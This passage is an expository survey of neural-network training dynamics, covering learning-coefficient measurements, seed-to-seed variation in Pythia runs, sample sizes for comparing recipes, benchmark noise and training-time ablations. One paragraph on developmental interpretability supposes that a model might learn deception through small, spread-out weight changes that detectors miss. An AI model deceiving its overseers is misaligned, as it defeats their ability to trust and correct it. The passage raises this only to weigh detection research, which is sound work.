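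Two theoretical problems remain. First, the coefficient is defined at a local minimum, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. The estimates were stable when the pull was strong enough, but that does not show what they measure. Second, the coefficient rises in the theory's standard examples, and Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the stages in which it falls is an open problem.

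### One attention head at a time

A single number for the whole network doesn't show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore sampled the weights of one attention head at a time and held all other weights fixed. This gave them a separate curve for each head in the same kind of two-layer language model.

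The curves started out similar and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped them by shape, and the groups matched the types of head the team had identified by other means. Some heads attended to the current or the previous token, some were induction heads, and the rest had mostly memorised multigrams (common sequences of tokens, possibly with other tokens in between). In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams tended to have higher coefficients. Heads with lower coefficients tended to carry out simple procedures, such as induction or matching brackets.

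Wang and colleagues also varied the text on which they measured the loss. On ordinary text, the two induction heads finished training with nearly the same coefficient, but on program code one had a much higher coefficient than the other. They predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code, and an independent experiment supported the prediction. When they disabled each head, the model's predictions that worsened most without this one involved punctuation and special characters more often than those that worsened most without the other.

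To see whether the layers worked together, Wang and colleagues measured the loss on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. At first the coefficients on this text resembled those on ordinary text. From about the third stage, the coefficients fell for the multigram heads in the first layer and rose for heads in the second. They concluded that the first-layer heads were switching from simple multigrams to more complex ones, which they handled together with the second layer. Other interpretability techniques also gave evidence for this multigram circuit, which nobody had described before.

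Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the values are accurate, but they expect the estimates to rank the heads in the same order as the true coefficients.

### The developmental interpretability programme

These studies belong to a research programme called developmental interpretability, named after developmental biology, which explains an adult organism by following its growth from an embryo. Its proponents think that enough of a network's structure, though not all of it, forms in phase transitions to make them an organising principle. They also think that transitions are easy to detect and that the structures formed in them may recur across networks, as organs do across animals of the same species.

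Supporters also see a use for these measurements in AI safety. With a detector that needs no prior knowledge of a mechanism, evaluators could learn when and where to look for a new ability, and developers might stop or redirect a run if a dangerous ability were forming. Supporters add that slow changes give people time to see where a model is heading, but that extrapolation fails when a change is sudden.

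Sceptics doubt that the behaviours people most care about form in this way. A model might learn deception through small changes spread over a large share of its weights, or through a huge number of tiny transitions that together look like a smooth curve. Sceptics also offer a simpler explanation for the stages in the small language model, which is that some abilities depend on others. A model cannot learn a three-token phrase before it can use token positions, or perform induction before some head attends to the previous token. Such dependencies would produce stages even without the mechanisms that singular learning theory proposes.

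The results for the small language model fit the sceptics' picture fairly well. During the last stage, which took up two thirds of the run, the loss fell almost as much as it had while the induction heads formed, yet the team found no particular change that explained the drop. Hoogland and colleagues themselves expect only large-scale changes to show up as separate stages. Measuring one component at a time helps, but it can miss a mechanism that several components share. Ji and colleagues found an example in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, where removing all eight heads of the first layer together did far more damage than the total from removing each head separately. Changes in a landscape measurement summed over the heads correlated at .71 with changes in the effects of removing heads individually, and at .03 with changes in the effect of removing them together.

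So far researchers have detected transitions only in retrospect. Barez and colleagues note that the evidence for the coefficient comes largely from matching its curve to known events after training, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition. Hoogland and colleagues' method of drawing boundaries makes prediction difficult, because a flat stretch in a smoothed curve is recognisable only after the curve rises or falls again.

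### Applications to larger models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals and colleagues applied the estimator to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the estimates with how far they could compress each model, for example by storing its weights at lower precision. The two were closely related, in some cases linearly. This supports reading the estimate as a measure of complexity, though it does not test whether the estimate can show when a mechanism forms.

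Ji and colleagues ran that test in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They first used interventions to identify 26 components that help the model close nested brackets correctly. Then they measured the loss landscape around all 144 attention heads and feedforward layers at each of the 154 checkpoints, and compared the measurements with the damage from removing each component.

Their most troubling result is that the sampler, with the standard settings of the software that most of this research uses, moved weights by about three times their typical size or more. In 48 trial runs, no sample path ended in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly unchanged, and most of the estimates were negative. When the pull was strong enough to keep the samples in that region, the loss no longer had a noticeable effect on them. Ji and colleagues did not test the 3-million-parameter model,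 so its stages may be unaffected, but we cannot assume that settings that work in a small model will work in a large one.

They therefore restricted the measurements to that region, where ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. The correction for directions flatter or steeper than a bowl was about 0.03% of the estimate. Changes in a component's total curvature between checkpoints had a median correlation of .51 with changes in the damage from removing it. Most of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model, because replacing each component's damage with the typical damage across all components still gave a correlation of .50.

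The number of directions in which the loss constrains a component is closer to what the coefficient should measure, and it was more specific. Changes in this number correlated at .40 with changes in the component's own effect and at .13 with the typical effect. For the 26 bracket components, however, the correlation was only .09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that the loss already constrained. The coefficient would not reflect this, for the same reason that it is equal for $w^2$ and $100w^2$.

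Estimates based on samples that left the region were still somewhat informative. Over the whole run, they rose along with the model's internal record of how far back the last unclosed bracket was, with a correlation of .46. But the correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next was .02, which is a poor result for a method meant to identify when events happen.

Another line of work uses the landscape to choose training data. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet start from susceptibilities, which measure how an average over weights near a checkpoint would respond if a training example counted slightly more. For small changes, the relation is approximately

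$$\Delta\mu\propto\chi\,\Delta h$$

where $\Delta h$ lists the changes in the examples' weightings, $\Delta\mu$ lists the resulting changes in the measured averages, and $\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities. Researchers can choose the $\Delta\mu$ they want, work backwards to a new weighting of the data, and train again.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026), by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, applies this method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores a language model's answers during later training, and it can pick up biases such as preferring long answers. The averages again come from samples near a checkpoint, so they may have the same problem that Ji and colleagues found. But retraining tests the method directly by showing whether the bias shrinks.

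## Repeating a run with different random seeds

If a model is less biased after retraining on reweighted data, the reweighting may be the reason, but part of the change may be chance, because training runs that differ only in their random seed also vary in bias. Before attributing the change to the reweighting, a researcher needs to know how much bias usually varies between such runs.

### What a seed controls

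A random seed is the starting value for a program that generates random-looking numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Often one seed controls both the initial weights and the order of the training text, so studying their effects separately requires two seeds, changed one at a time.

Van der Wal and colleagues released six such runs for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Three change only the data seed, and three change only the initial weights. A new data seed changes both the order of the text and the contents of each training passage, because the software shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length passages.

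Each set has only four runs, counting the original, so it gives a rough measure of spread. If results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be from 0.57 to 3.7 times the one calculated from four runs. The six new runs could show that one source of chance has a much larger effect than the other, but not much more.

For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained two sets of one-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot with the initial weights also tended to vary a lot with the data order. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Dodge and colleagues concluded from fine-tuning experiments in 2020 that the two sources contribute equally to the variation between runs. An experimenter who varies only one of them will probably underestimate how much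 repeated runs differ.

### Runs, checkpoints and test questions

A model that answers 60% of 1,000 test questions correctly would probably score slightly differently on another 1,000 questions of the same kind. The standard error from the choice of questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ for a score $p$ on $N$ questions, or about 1.5 percentage points here.

The score also changes between neighbouring checkpoints of one run, even though the questions stay the same. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. To measure variation between runs separately from this fluctuation, they average each run's score over its final checkpoints, then take the standard deviation of those averages across runs.

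Adding test questions reduces only the error due to the choice of questions. Averaging checkpoints smooths the fluctuation within a run, but if a run has gone badly, all its late checkpoints will share the problem, and only more runs can reveal it. Published error bars often account only for the choice of questions, which can be badly misleading. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Heineman and colleagues found little error from the choice of questions but large swings from one checkpoint to the next.

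### Fifty runs of Pythia

PolyPythias, by van der Wal and colleagues, is the largest public set of repeated language-model runs. It adds nine new seeds to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The 45 new runs have about 7,000 checkpoints in all. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and the data order.

Most of the team's measurements were stable across seeds. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy, and they began to answer better than chance at about step 1,000 in every run. The team also trained probes to read grammatical and semantic information, such as parts of speech and named entities, from the models' internal states. The probes improved along similar curves in every run. Gender bias scores varied much more, but the team suspects that this came from small, unreliable tests rather than real differences between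 the models.

Similar accuracy does not mean that the models give the same answers. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer on 62.5% of questions. The team thinks that all the models were at first choosing the same wrong answers, so the early peak is probably not a sign of good performance.

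Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that PolyPythias models give to the next token. For two models with probabilities $p$ and $p'$, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

which is zero when the models agree exactly. They averaged it over 4,662 tokens of text and over pairs of seeds. Until step 16 nothing much changed. The models then became rapidly more alike until step 256, as all of them learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart again while learning to use the context, although the loss of every model was falling. After that the larger models slowly grew more alike, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. On rare tokens, the models finished further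 apart than they started.

Fehlauer and colleagues note that the last turning point occurs as induction heads form, and suggest that these heads may stabilise training. The turning point also falls near the end of the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises, and they acknowledge that the warm-up may have affected the pattern. Runs with a different warm-up could distinguish between the two explanations.

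### The two runs that failed

Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, went wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues found them by looking for final accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for that model size. The accuracy of both runs dropped suddenly, and they were the only runs with spikes in the training loss.

The team then applied Hu and colleagues' training maps, which use summary measurements of the weights to assign every checkpoint to one of a few states. The eight healthy runs went through states 0 to 4 in order. The failing runs entered state 2 too early and never reached state 3. They jumped to state 4 while the singular values of their weight matrices became more spread out. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. When their spread collapsed, the runs fell back to state 0 and their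 accuracy dropped sharply.

The early entry into state 2 did not work as a warning sign in practice, even though it came long before the scores suffered. The team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to reliably predict final accuracy from the time spent in each state. Stopping a bad run at that point would save only about a sixth of its compute.

Even for complete runs, the $R^2$ of .99 overstates how well the maps predict accuracy. The regression used only ten runs, and seed 4 was so far below the others that fitting this one run well accounts for most of the high $R^2$. At the other four sizes, where no run failed, $R^2$ ranged from .03 to .75. Five state counts with a fixed total, fitted to ten runs, would give an average $R^2$ of about .44 even if they were unrelated to accuracy. The maps seem useful for distinguishing failed runs from successful ones, but there is little evidence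 that they can be used to rank the successful runs.

More promisingly, states defined on the 31-, 70- or 160-million-parameter models fitted the larger model's final accuracy almost as well as its own states did, but states from the 14-million-parameter model did not. Two failures are too few to show whether small models can be used to warn of failures in large ones generally.

### The same job in different layers

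A different seed can change how a model does a task without changing when or how well it learns the task. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) repeated their analysis of ambiguous words such as "lamb" on the nine new seeds of the 14-million-parameter model. In every run, performance improved sharply at similar checkpoints, and attention to the disambiguating word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the attention head that attended most strongly to that word was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

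Rivière and Trott disabled the heads in the original model but measured only attention in these repeats. The head in layer 4 is therefore a good candidate for the same job, but they have not shown that the model depends on it.

Whether a difference between runs counts as noise depends on the research question. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who average over seeds assume, often without saying so, that the details of individual runs need no explanation. That assumption is reasonable for an engineer comparing two datasets, but a researcher who wants to know why a circuit forms where it does needs the details that averaging removes.

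### When the average describes no run

An average over seeds can hide that some runs learn a skill and others do not. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high and a low cluster. As the models grew, the most common score jumped suddenly from low to high, while the share of runs that scored above 20% rose much more gradually.

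If a share $\pi$ of runs succeed, with an average score of $\mu_s$, and the rest average $\mu_f$, the overall average is

$$\bar m=\pi\mu_s+(1-\pi)\mu_f$$

Increasing a model's size can raise either the chance that a run succeeds or the score of a successful run. Because runs of the same size can succeed or fail, someone who trains only one model at each size may see a sudden jump in scores or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds.

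The success rate and the average accuracy of successful runs can move in opposite directions. In a counting task with 250 seeds per model size, average accuracy across all runs fell over a range of increasing widths and then recovered, while the average for successful runs rose throughout. Suppose a wider model succeeds in 50% of runs instead of 80%, but its successful runs average 80% accuracy instead of 70%. If failed runs score zero, the overall average falls from 56% to 40%.

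An average score can hide large differences between runs. In one experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they applied neither consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored 0%. If seven in ten six-layer models had learned the right rule and the rest the wrong one, their average would also have been 70%.

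*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* tested larger models by retraining parts of existing ones instead of training them from scratch 80 times. It reset the final attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam set. With 10% exam questions in the mix, the half-billion-parameter models split into one cluster near 0% accuracy and another at or above 25%, the score for guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around 25% or higher. However, the models in the low cluster failed to produce a valid multiple-choice answer. The split is therefore mostly about learning a format, and it may not apply to harder skills or to complete training runs.

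Complete runs show something similar, though with fewer seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all ten Pythia runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to continue a repeated pattern of numbers, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The step at which the skill appeared also varied by seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

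To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues then took two neighbouring checkpoints, one from just before the skill appeared and one from just after. They ran the earlier model on the prompt but replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with the later model's. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. Some recovery was to be expected, because they chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, but the result still shows that the rest of the earlier model already had most of what the skill needs. On this account, a run fails because it never learns the right attention patterns, and a model with more heads may have more chances to learn them.

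The random timing seems to conflict with the regular timing that Rivière and Trott found, but the two studies tested different skills, and Baherwani and colleagues used only one prompt to judge when each skill appeared. Skills needed for most text may well appear at regular times, while the timing of rarer skills varies by seed. This would fit Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that models agree on common tokens and differ on rare ones.

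Two or three runs are not enough to rule out that a network can learn a skill. If each run has a 30% chance of success, three runs will all fail about a third of the time. It takes nine runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

### How many runs a comparison needs

When the scores form a single cluster, an engineer can calculate how many runs are needed to compare two recipes. Suppose the engineer trains $n$ models with each recipe, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. At the usual 5% significance level, the engineer accepts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

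If the true difference $\delta$ were exactly that large, bad luck would push the measured one below the threshold half the time. To pass the threshold 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad n=2\,(2.80)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

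The formula assumes that the engineer already knows $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ has to be estimated from the same runs, a t-test is appropriate, and it sets a higher threshold for small groups.

| True difference | Runs per recipe, $\sigma$ known | Runs per recipe, t-test |
|---|---|---|
| $2\sigma$ | 4 | 6 |
| $\sigma$ | 16 | 17 |
| $\sigma/2$ | 64 | 64 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. With four runs per recipe, a t-test would detect a difference of two standard deviations about 65% of the time.

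Dwyer (2026), in *A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics*, gives a realistic value of $\sigma$ for a very small model. The final losses of six runs of a 4-million-parameter model on simple stories had a standard deviation of 0.0355. Detecting an improvement of 0.01 in final loss would take about 202 runs per recipe. Six runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, and $n$ depends on its square, so the true requirement could be anywhere from about 80 to 1,200 runs. At the lowest point of the loss curve, after 4 million tokens, the standard deviation was 0.0166, and about 44 runs per recipe would be enough. The loss then rose from 2.80 to 3.90 by the end of the run, so a better-tuned setup might well have less spread.

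Small models make this many runs practical. By Lourie and colleagues' estimate, 16 runs of each of two recipes at 134 million parameters take half as much compute as a single run at one billion. Using the same seeds for both recipes can reduce the number of runs needed. If scores from matching seeds have a correlation of $r$, the number falls to about $16(1-r)\sigma^2/\delta^2$, but it isn't safe to assume that $r$ is high without measuring it.

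When outcomes fall into two clusters, it makes more sense to compare success rates. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from an 80% one with the same power takes nearly 40 runs per recipe. Ten seeds, as in PolyPythias, can show that outcomes vary but can rarely show that one recipe succeeds more often than another. All these numbers are for one planned comparison, and an automated search that tries hundreds of changes will accept some useless ones by chance.

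### Choosing a less noisy benchmark

Another way to need fewer runs is to make the measurement better. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of a model's last $n$ checkpoints, also divided by the average:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|\,/\,\bar m}{\text{SD}(\text{last } n \text{ checkpoints})\,/\,\bar m}$$

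If a group of models scores between 35% and 45% with an average of 40%, and scores at late checkpoints have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the signal is 10/40, or 0.25, the noise is 1/40, or 0.025, and the ratio is 10. One very poor model can inflate the signal even if the others are impossible to tell apart. However, the team tried many other measures of spread and got similar results.

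They tested the ratio on DataDecide, a collection of models trained on 25 different sets of text. Across benchmarks, the ratio had a correlation of .79 with decision accuracy, the share of pairs of training sets that small models rank in the same order as one-billion-parameter models. Signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors of decision accuracy.

Measuring checkpoint noise needs no extra training. In the team's 20 repeated runs, benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also varied more between initial weights ($R^2$ of .82) and data orders (.86). Checkpoint noise is therefore a good way to find out which benchmarks are noisy, but it may be much smaller than the variation between runs, so an engineer who puts it into the sample-size formula may get far too small a number. Five checkpoints give a rough estimate of checkpoint noise, and about 20 are needed to get within 20% of its true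 value on most benchmarks.

The simplest remedy is to average a model's scores over its last few checkpoints. Doing this for both small and large models raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%, though the gain on most individual benchmarks was below one point. Averaging also helped in comparisons of unfinished runs.

Replacing accuracy with bits per byte made a much bigger difference. Bits per byte is the surprisal of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this change raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.9 to 88.6, and decision accuracy between 150 million and one billion parameters rose from 51% to 90%. A small model solves almost none of these problems, so its accuracy is mostly luck, but the probability it gives to the correct answer still rises with better data.

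This improved decision accuracy on 90% of benchmarks. But the team defines decision accuracy using the same metric to rank both the small and the large models. A ranking by bits per byte can be very consistent across sizes and still differ from a ranking by problems solved, which is usually what the developer cares about.

A third remedy is to drop the noisiest parts of a test. A subset of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full test, and using only that subset raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Some of the noise comes from bad questions. In 20 subjects, at least 5% of the questions contain errors, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Subjects picked after seeing the scores may have high ratios partly by chance, so a developer should check the selection on new models.

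### When there is only one run

Developers rarely repeat the training of a frontier model. They can still estimate the error from the test questions and the fluctuation between late checkpoints, but neither estimate shows what another seed would have produced. All late checkpoints share the same initial weights and nearly all of the same training history, so if the run missed a skill that most runs acquire, every late checkpoint will lack it.

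Smaller models supply the missing information only if the variation changes predictably with size, and the evidence for that is mixed. Larger Pythia models agreed more closely on the next token and acquired skills more reliably. But the only failed runs in PolyPythias were two of the ten at the largest size. That result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%, which is too wide a range to extrapolate to a model a thousand times larger. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds in 2024, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* cites their work as evidence that results on unfamiliar kinds of test still vary at that size.

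A single run can show that a recipe is able to produce a skill, but not how often it would. If the skill doesn't appear, the model may still have been large enough to learn it. In the addition experiments, some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did. Likewise, if two frontier models trained once each differ by less than the usual gap between repeats, the difference is almost no evidence about which recipe is better.

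Much of this uncertainty is irrelevant to people who use or regulate one model, because they need to know what the existing weights do and can test those directly. The seed matters again when the developer changes the training recipe and trains a successor.

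## Ablations and interventions during training

Repeating a run with new seeds shows how much the outcome varies when the recipe stays the same. In an ablation, researchers change one part of the recipe and train again to find out what that part does. The part can be a layer, a setting, some of the training text, or a mechanism that would otherwise form inside the network.

### A fair comparison

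A sound ablation has a baseline, a single change, the same compute or data on both sides, settings tuned separately for each side, and enough seeds to tell the effect from chance. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, came close to this standard with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The ingredient under test was the Canon layer, which lets each position in the text draw directly on the three before it:

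$$y_t=x_t+\sum_{i=0}^{3}w_i\odot x_{t-i}$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector at position $t$, $y_t$ replaces it, the $w_i$ are learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. An ordinary transformer needs attention to do this.

Allen-Zhu trained 16 transformers, half of them with Canon layers. Each model with Canon layers was paired with one without them that had the same text, data order, seed and schedule. Every model was trained at its two best learning rates from a wider search. In all four combinations of model size and training length, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them by 0.6 to 1.3 points on the average of 13 benchmarks.

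Tuning the baseline matters because inventors tend to spend more effort tuning their own method. Allen-Zhu cites a study by Wen and colleagues of new optimisers whose advocates had reported savings of 29–50% over the standard AdamW. The study found a saving of at most 9% over well-tuned AdamW for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Poor tuning can distort comparisons of training data in the same way.

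Models trained on the same amount of data can use different amounts of compute. The 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers reached the baseline's final score on the MMLU exam questions with about 28% fewer tokens. The extra layers make each step 2–3% slower, so it took about 26% less time. With the first, unoptimised version of the layers, which slowed training by about 14%, the reduction in time would have been about 18%.

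Two weaknesses remain. The models with Canon layers also encoded token positions differently, which may explain some of the gain. Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate but not the seed, because one 8-billion-parameter run costs about $100,000 in compute.

### Changes that depend on each other

Testing one change at a time can miss ingredients that work only in combination. In an induction circuit, for example, the previous-token head and the induction head presumably do little to lower the loss unless both are present. Suppose a researcher could allow or prevent each head separately and measured these losses:

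| | No induction head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| No previous-token head | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Previous-token head | 3.00 | 2.60 |

Adding either head to the baseline achieves nothing, so two separate ablations would reject both. Removing either head from the full model costs 0.40, and adding up these two effects would give 0.80, twice the real benefit. The interaction measures how much the effect of one change depends on the other:

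$$I=(L_{AB}-L_B)-(L_A-L_0)$$

$L_0$ is the loss with neither change, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the losses with only A and only B, and $L_{AB}$ is the loss with both. Here $I$ is −0.40. Estimating an interaction takes four groups of runs instead of two, and each group must be twice as large to give the same precision as a simple comparison.

Ingredients can also replace each other. Allen-Zhu compared two linear models, which replace attention with a memory of fixed size. Gated linear attention simply adds each new item to a slowly fading memory. Gated DeltaNet first reads what the memory already holds and writes only a correction. With 1.3 billion parameters, improved versions of the two had these average benchmark scores:

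| | Without Canon layers | With Canon layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 56.9 | 59.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 | 59.4 |

The correction step improves the result by 1.1 points without Canon layers and worsens it by 0.3 points with them. Allen-Zhu suggests that the step mostly helped the model use neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do directly. At 8 billion parameters, the corresponding differences are 0.4 and 0.2 points, which are too small to interpret without repeating the runs with different seeds.

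### Forked runs

An ablation can start from a partly trained model instead of random weights. In a forked run, researchers copy one checkpoint, including the optimiser's internal state, and continue training the copies under two conditions. The copies share the same training up to the fork, so only the remaining steps need new compute. But even a small change can make a run develop differently, just as a new data order would. Researchers therefore need to know how far two copies diverge when only the data order differs.

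Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured this in image classifiers. They trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and trained each to the end with its own random data order and random alterations of the images. Then they tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two results, $W_1$ and $W_2$. The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss at its ends:

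$$B(W_1,W_2)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}L\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(W_1)+L(W_2)\big)$$

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero. Frankle and colleagues measured the barrier using the error rate instead of the loss $L$, and counted a barrier below 2 percentage points as zero. They called a network stable from the first fork point at which its copies were linearly mode connected.

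| Network | Image collection | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

When the team forked the four larger networks at the start, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Copies that fork later have less time to drift apart, so the team repeated the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with a full-length run for every copy, and got the same results. The table uses error on test images. When measured on training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any fork point the team tried.

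Two networks can compute the same function and still have a loss barrier between them. For example, a network that computes $y=w_1w_2x$ doubles its input with weights 1 and 2, and also with weights −1 and −2. Halfway between these settings, both weights are zero, so the output is zero and the squared error for an input of 1 is 4. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) mentions a proof that networks that cannot be linearly connected differ in mechanism, but this can hold only after accounting for symmetries such as this change of sign.

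If researchers fork a network before it is stable, they need several data orders for each condition, because one pair of copies could differ greatly by chance. A later fork is less noisy, but the change may come too late to have its full effect. The percentages in the table come from image classifiers and may be quite different for language models.

### Changing the training text

Pythia tested whether changing pronouns late in training could reduce gender bias. The researchers resumed training from a checkpoint and replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of the text, about 21 billion tokens. They did this for four model sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and also tried changing the last 21% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The original runs served as controls because they had used the same passages with the pronouns unchanged.

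The test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version. The replacement reduced this preference at every model size, and most in the larger models, which had started out more biased. General language performance hardly changed. However, van der Wal and colleagues later found that gender bias scores vary a good deal between seeds. The replacement also went in only one direction, so the models may have become more likely to use feminine words everywhere without losing the association between gender and occupation.

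In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) changed only the order of the training text. They trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. They used all four orders for models with 14 to 410 million parameters, but only the shuffled and verb-sorted orders for the one-billion-parameter model.

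One measure of stability was the gradient noise scale,

$$\mathcal B=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\|G\|^2}$$

which divides the variance of the gradient between batches by the squared length of the average gradient. Random order gave noisier gradients in models of 14 to 70 million parameters. In models of up to 160 million, it also led to a late spike in which a few directions came to dominate the output matrix, and the loss got worse. The sorted orders avoided the spike. At 410 million parameters the differences had nearly disappeared, and they were small at one billion.

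An engineer who had tested only the small models might have adopted a curriculum that does little for larger ones. But the models also differed in how many tokens they trained on per parameter. Every model trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 21,000 per parameter for the smallest and about 300 for the largest. After 60 billion tokens, most of the small models still showed no spike, although the smallest had already trained on more tokens per parameter than the 410-million-parameter model would by the end of training. The larger models might therefore develop the same problem if they trained for much longer.

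It is also unclear which property of the order helped. Training on the verb order in reverse lost much of the gain in accuracy, so direction matters. However, sorting by these scores also changes when the model sees each kind of source. The word-frequency order, for example, put much of the program code early and much of the general web text late.

### Suppressing a structure while it forms

Researchers can also intervene on a mechanism inside the network. Disabling it after training shows whether the trained network depends on it, but not whether the network needed it in order to learn.

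In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied this in BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds". To measure this syntactic attention structure, the team picked the best head for each type of relation and counted how often its strongest link matched a grammatical annotation of the sentence.

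In three runs with different seeds, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of the drop and soon levelled off, while the loss kept falling. The models improved sharply only after that on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Continuous versions of both measures showed the same jumps.

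This order suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention structure. But across 25 finished BERT models with different seeds, those with more of the structure did not have better grammar scores. All 25 had fairly similar amounts of it, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the amount directly by adding a term to the loss:

$$L(x)=L_{\text{MLM}}(x)+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

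$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's usual loss, $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Attention structure | Loss | Grammar (BLiMP) | Language understanding (GLUE) |
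|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the sudden improvement in grammar never occurred. The models still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have learned a good deal of grammar in other ways. The penalty also discourages heads from passing any kind of information between related words, which may partly explain why grammar suffered. Grammar scores improved only after the structure appeared, even when the intervention made it appear at a different time, which supports the team's explanation.

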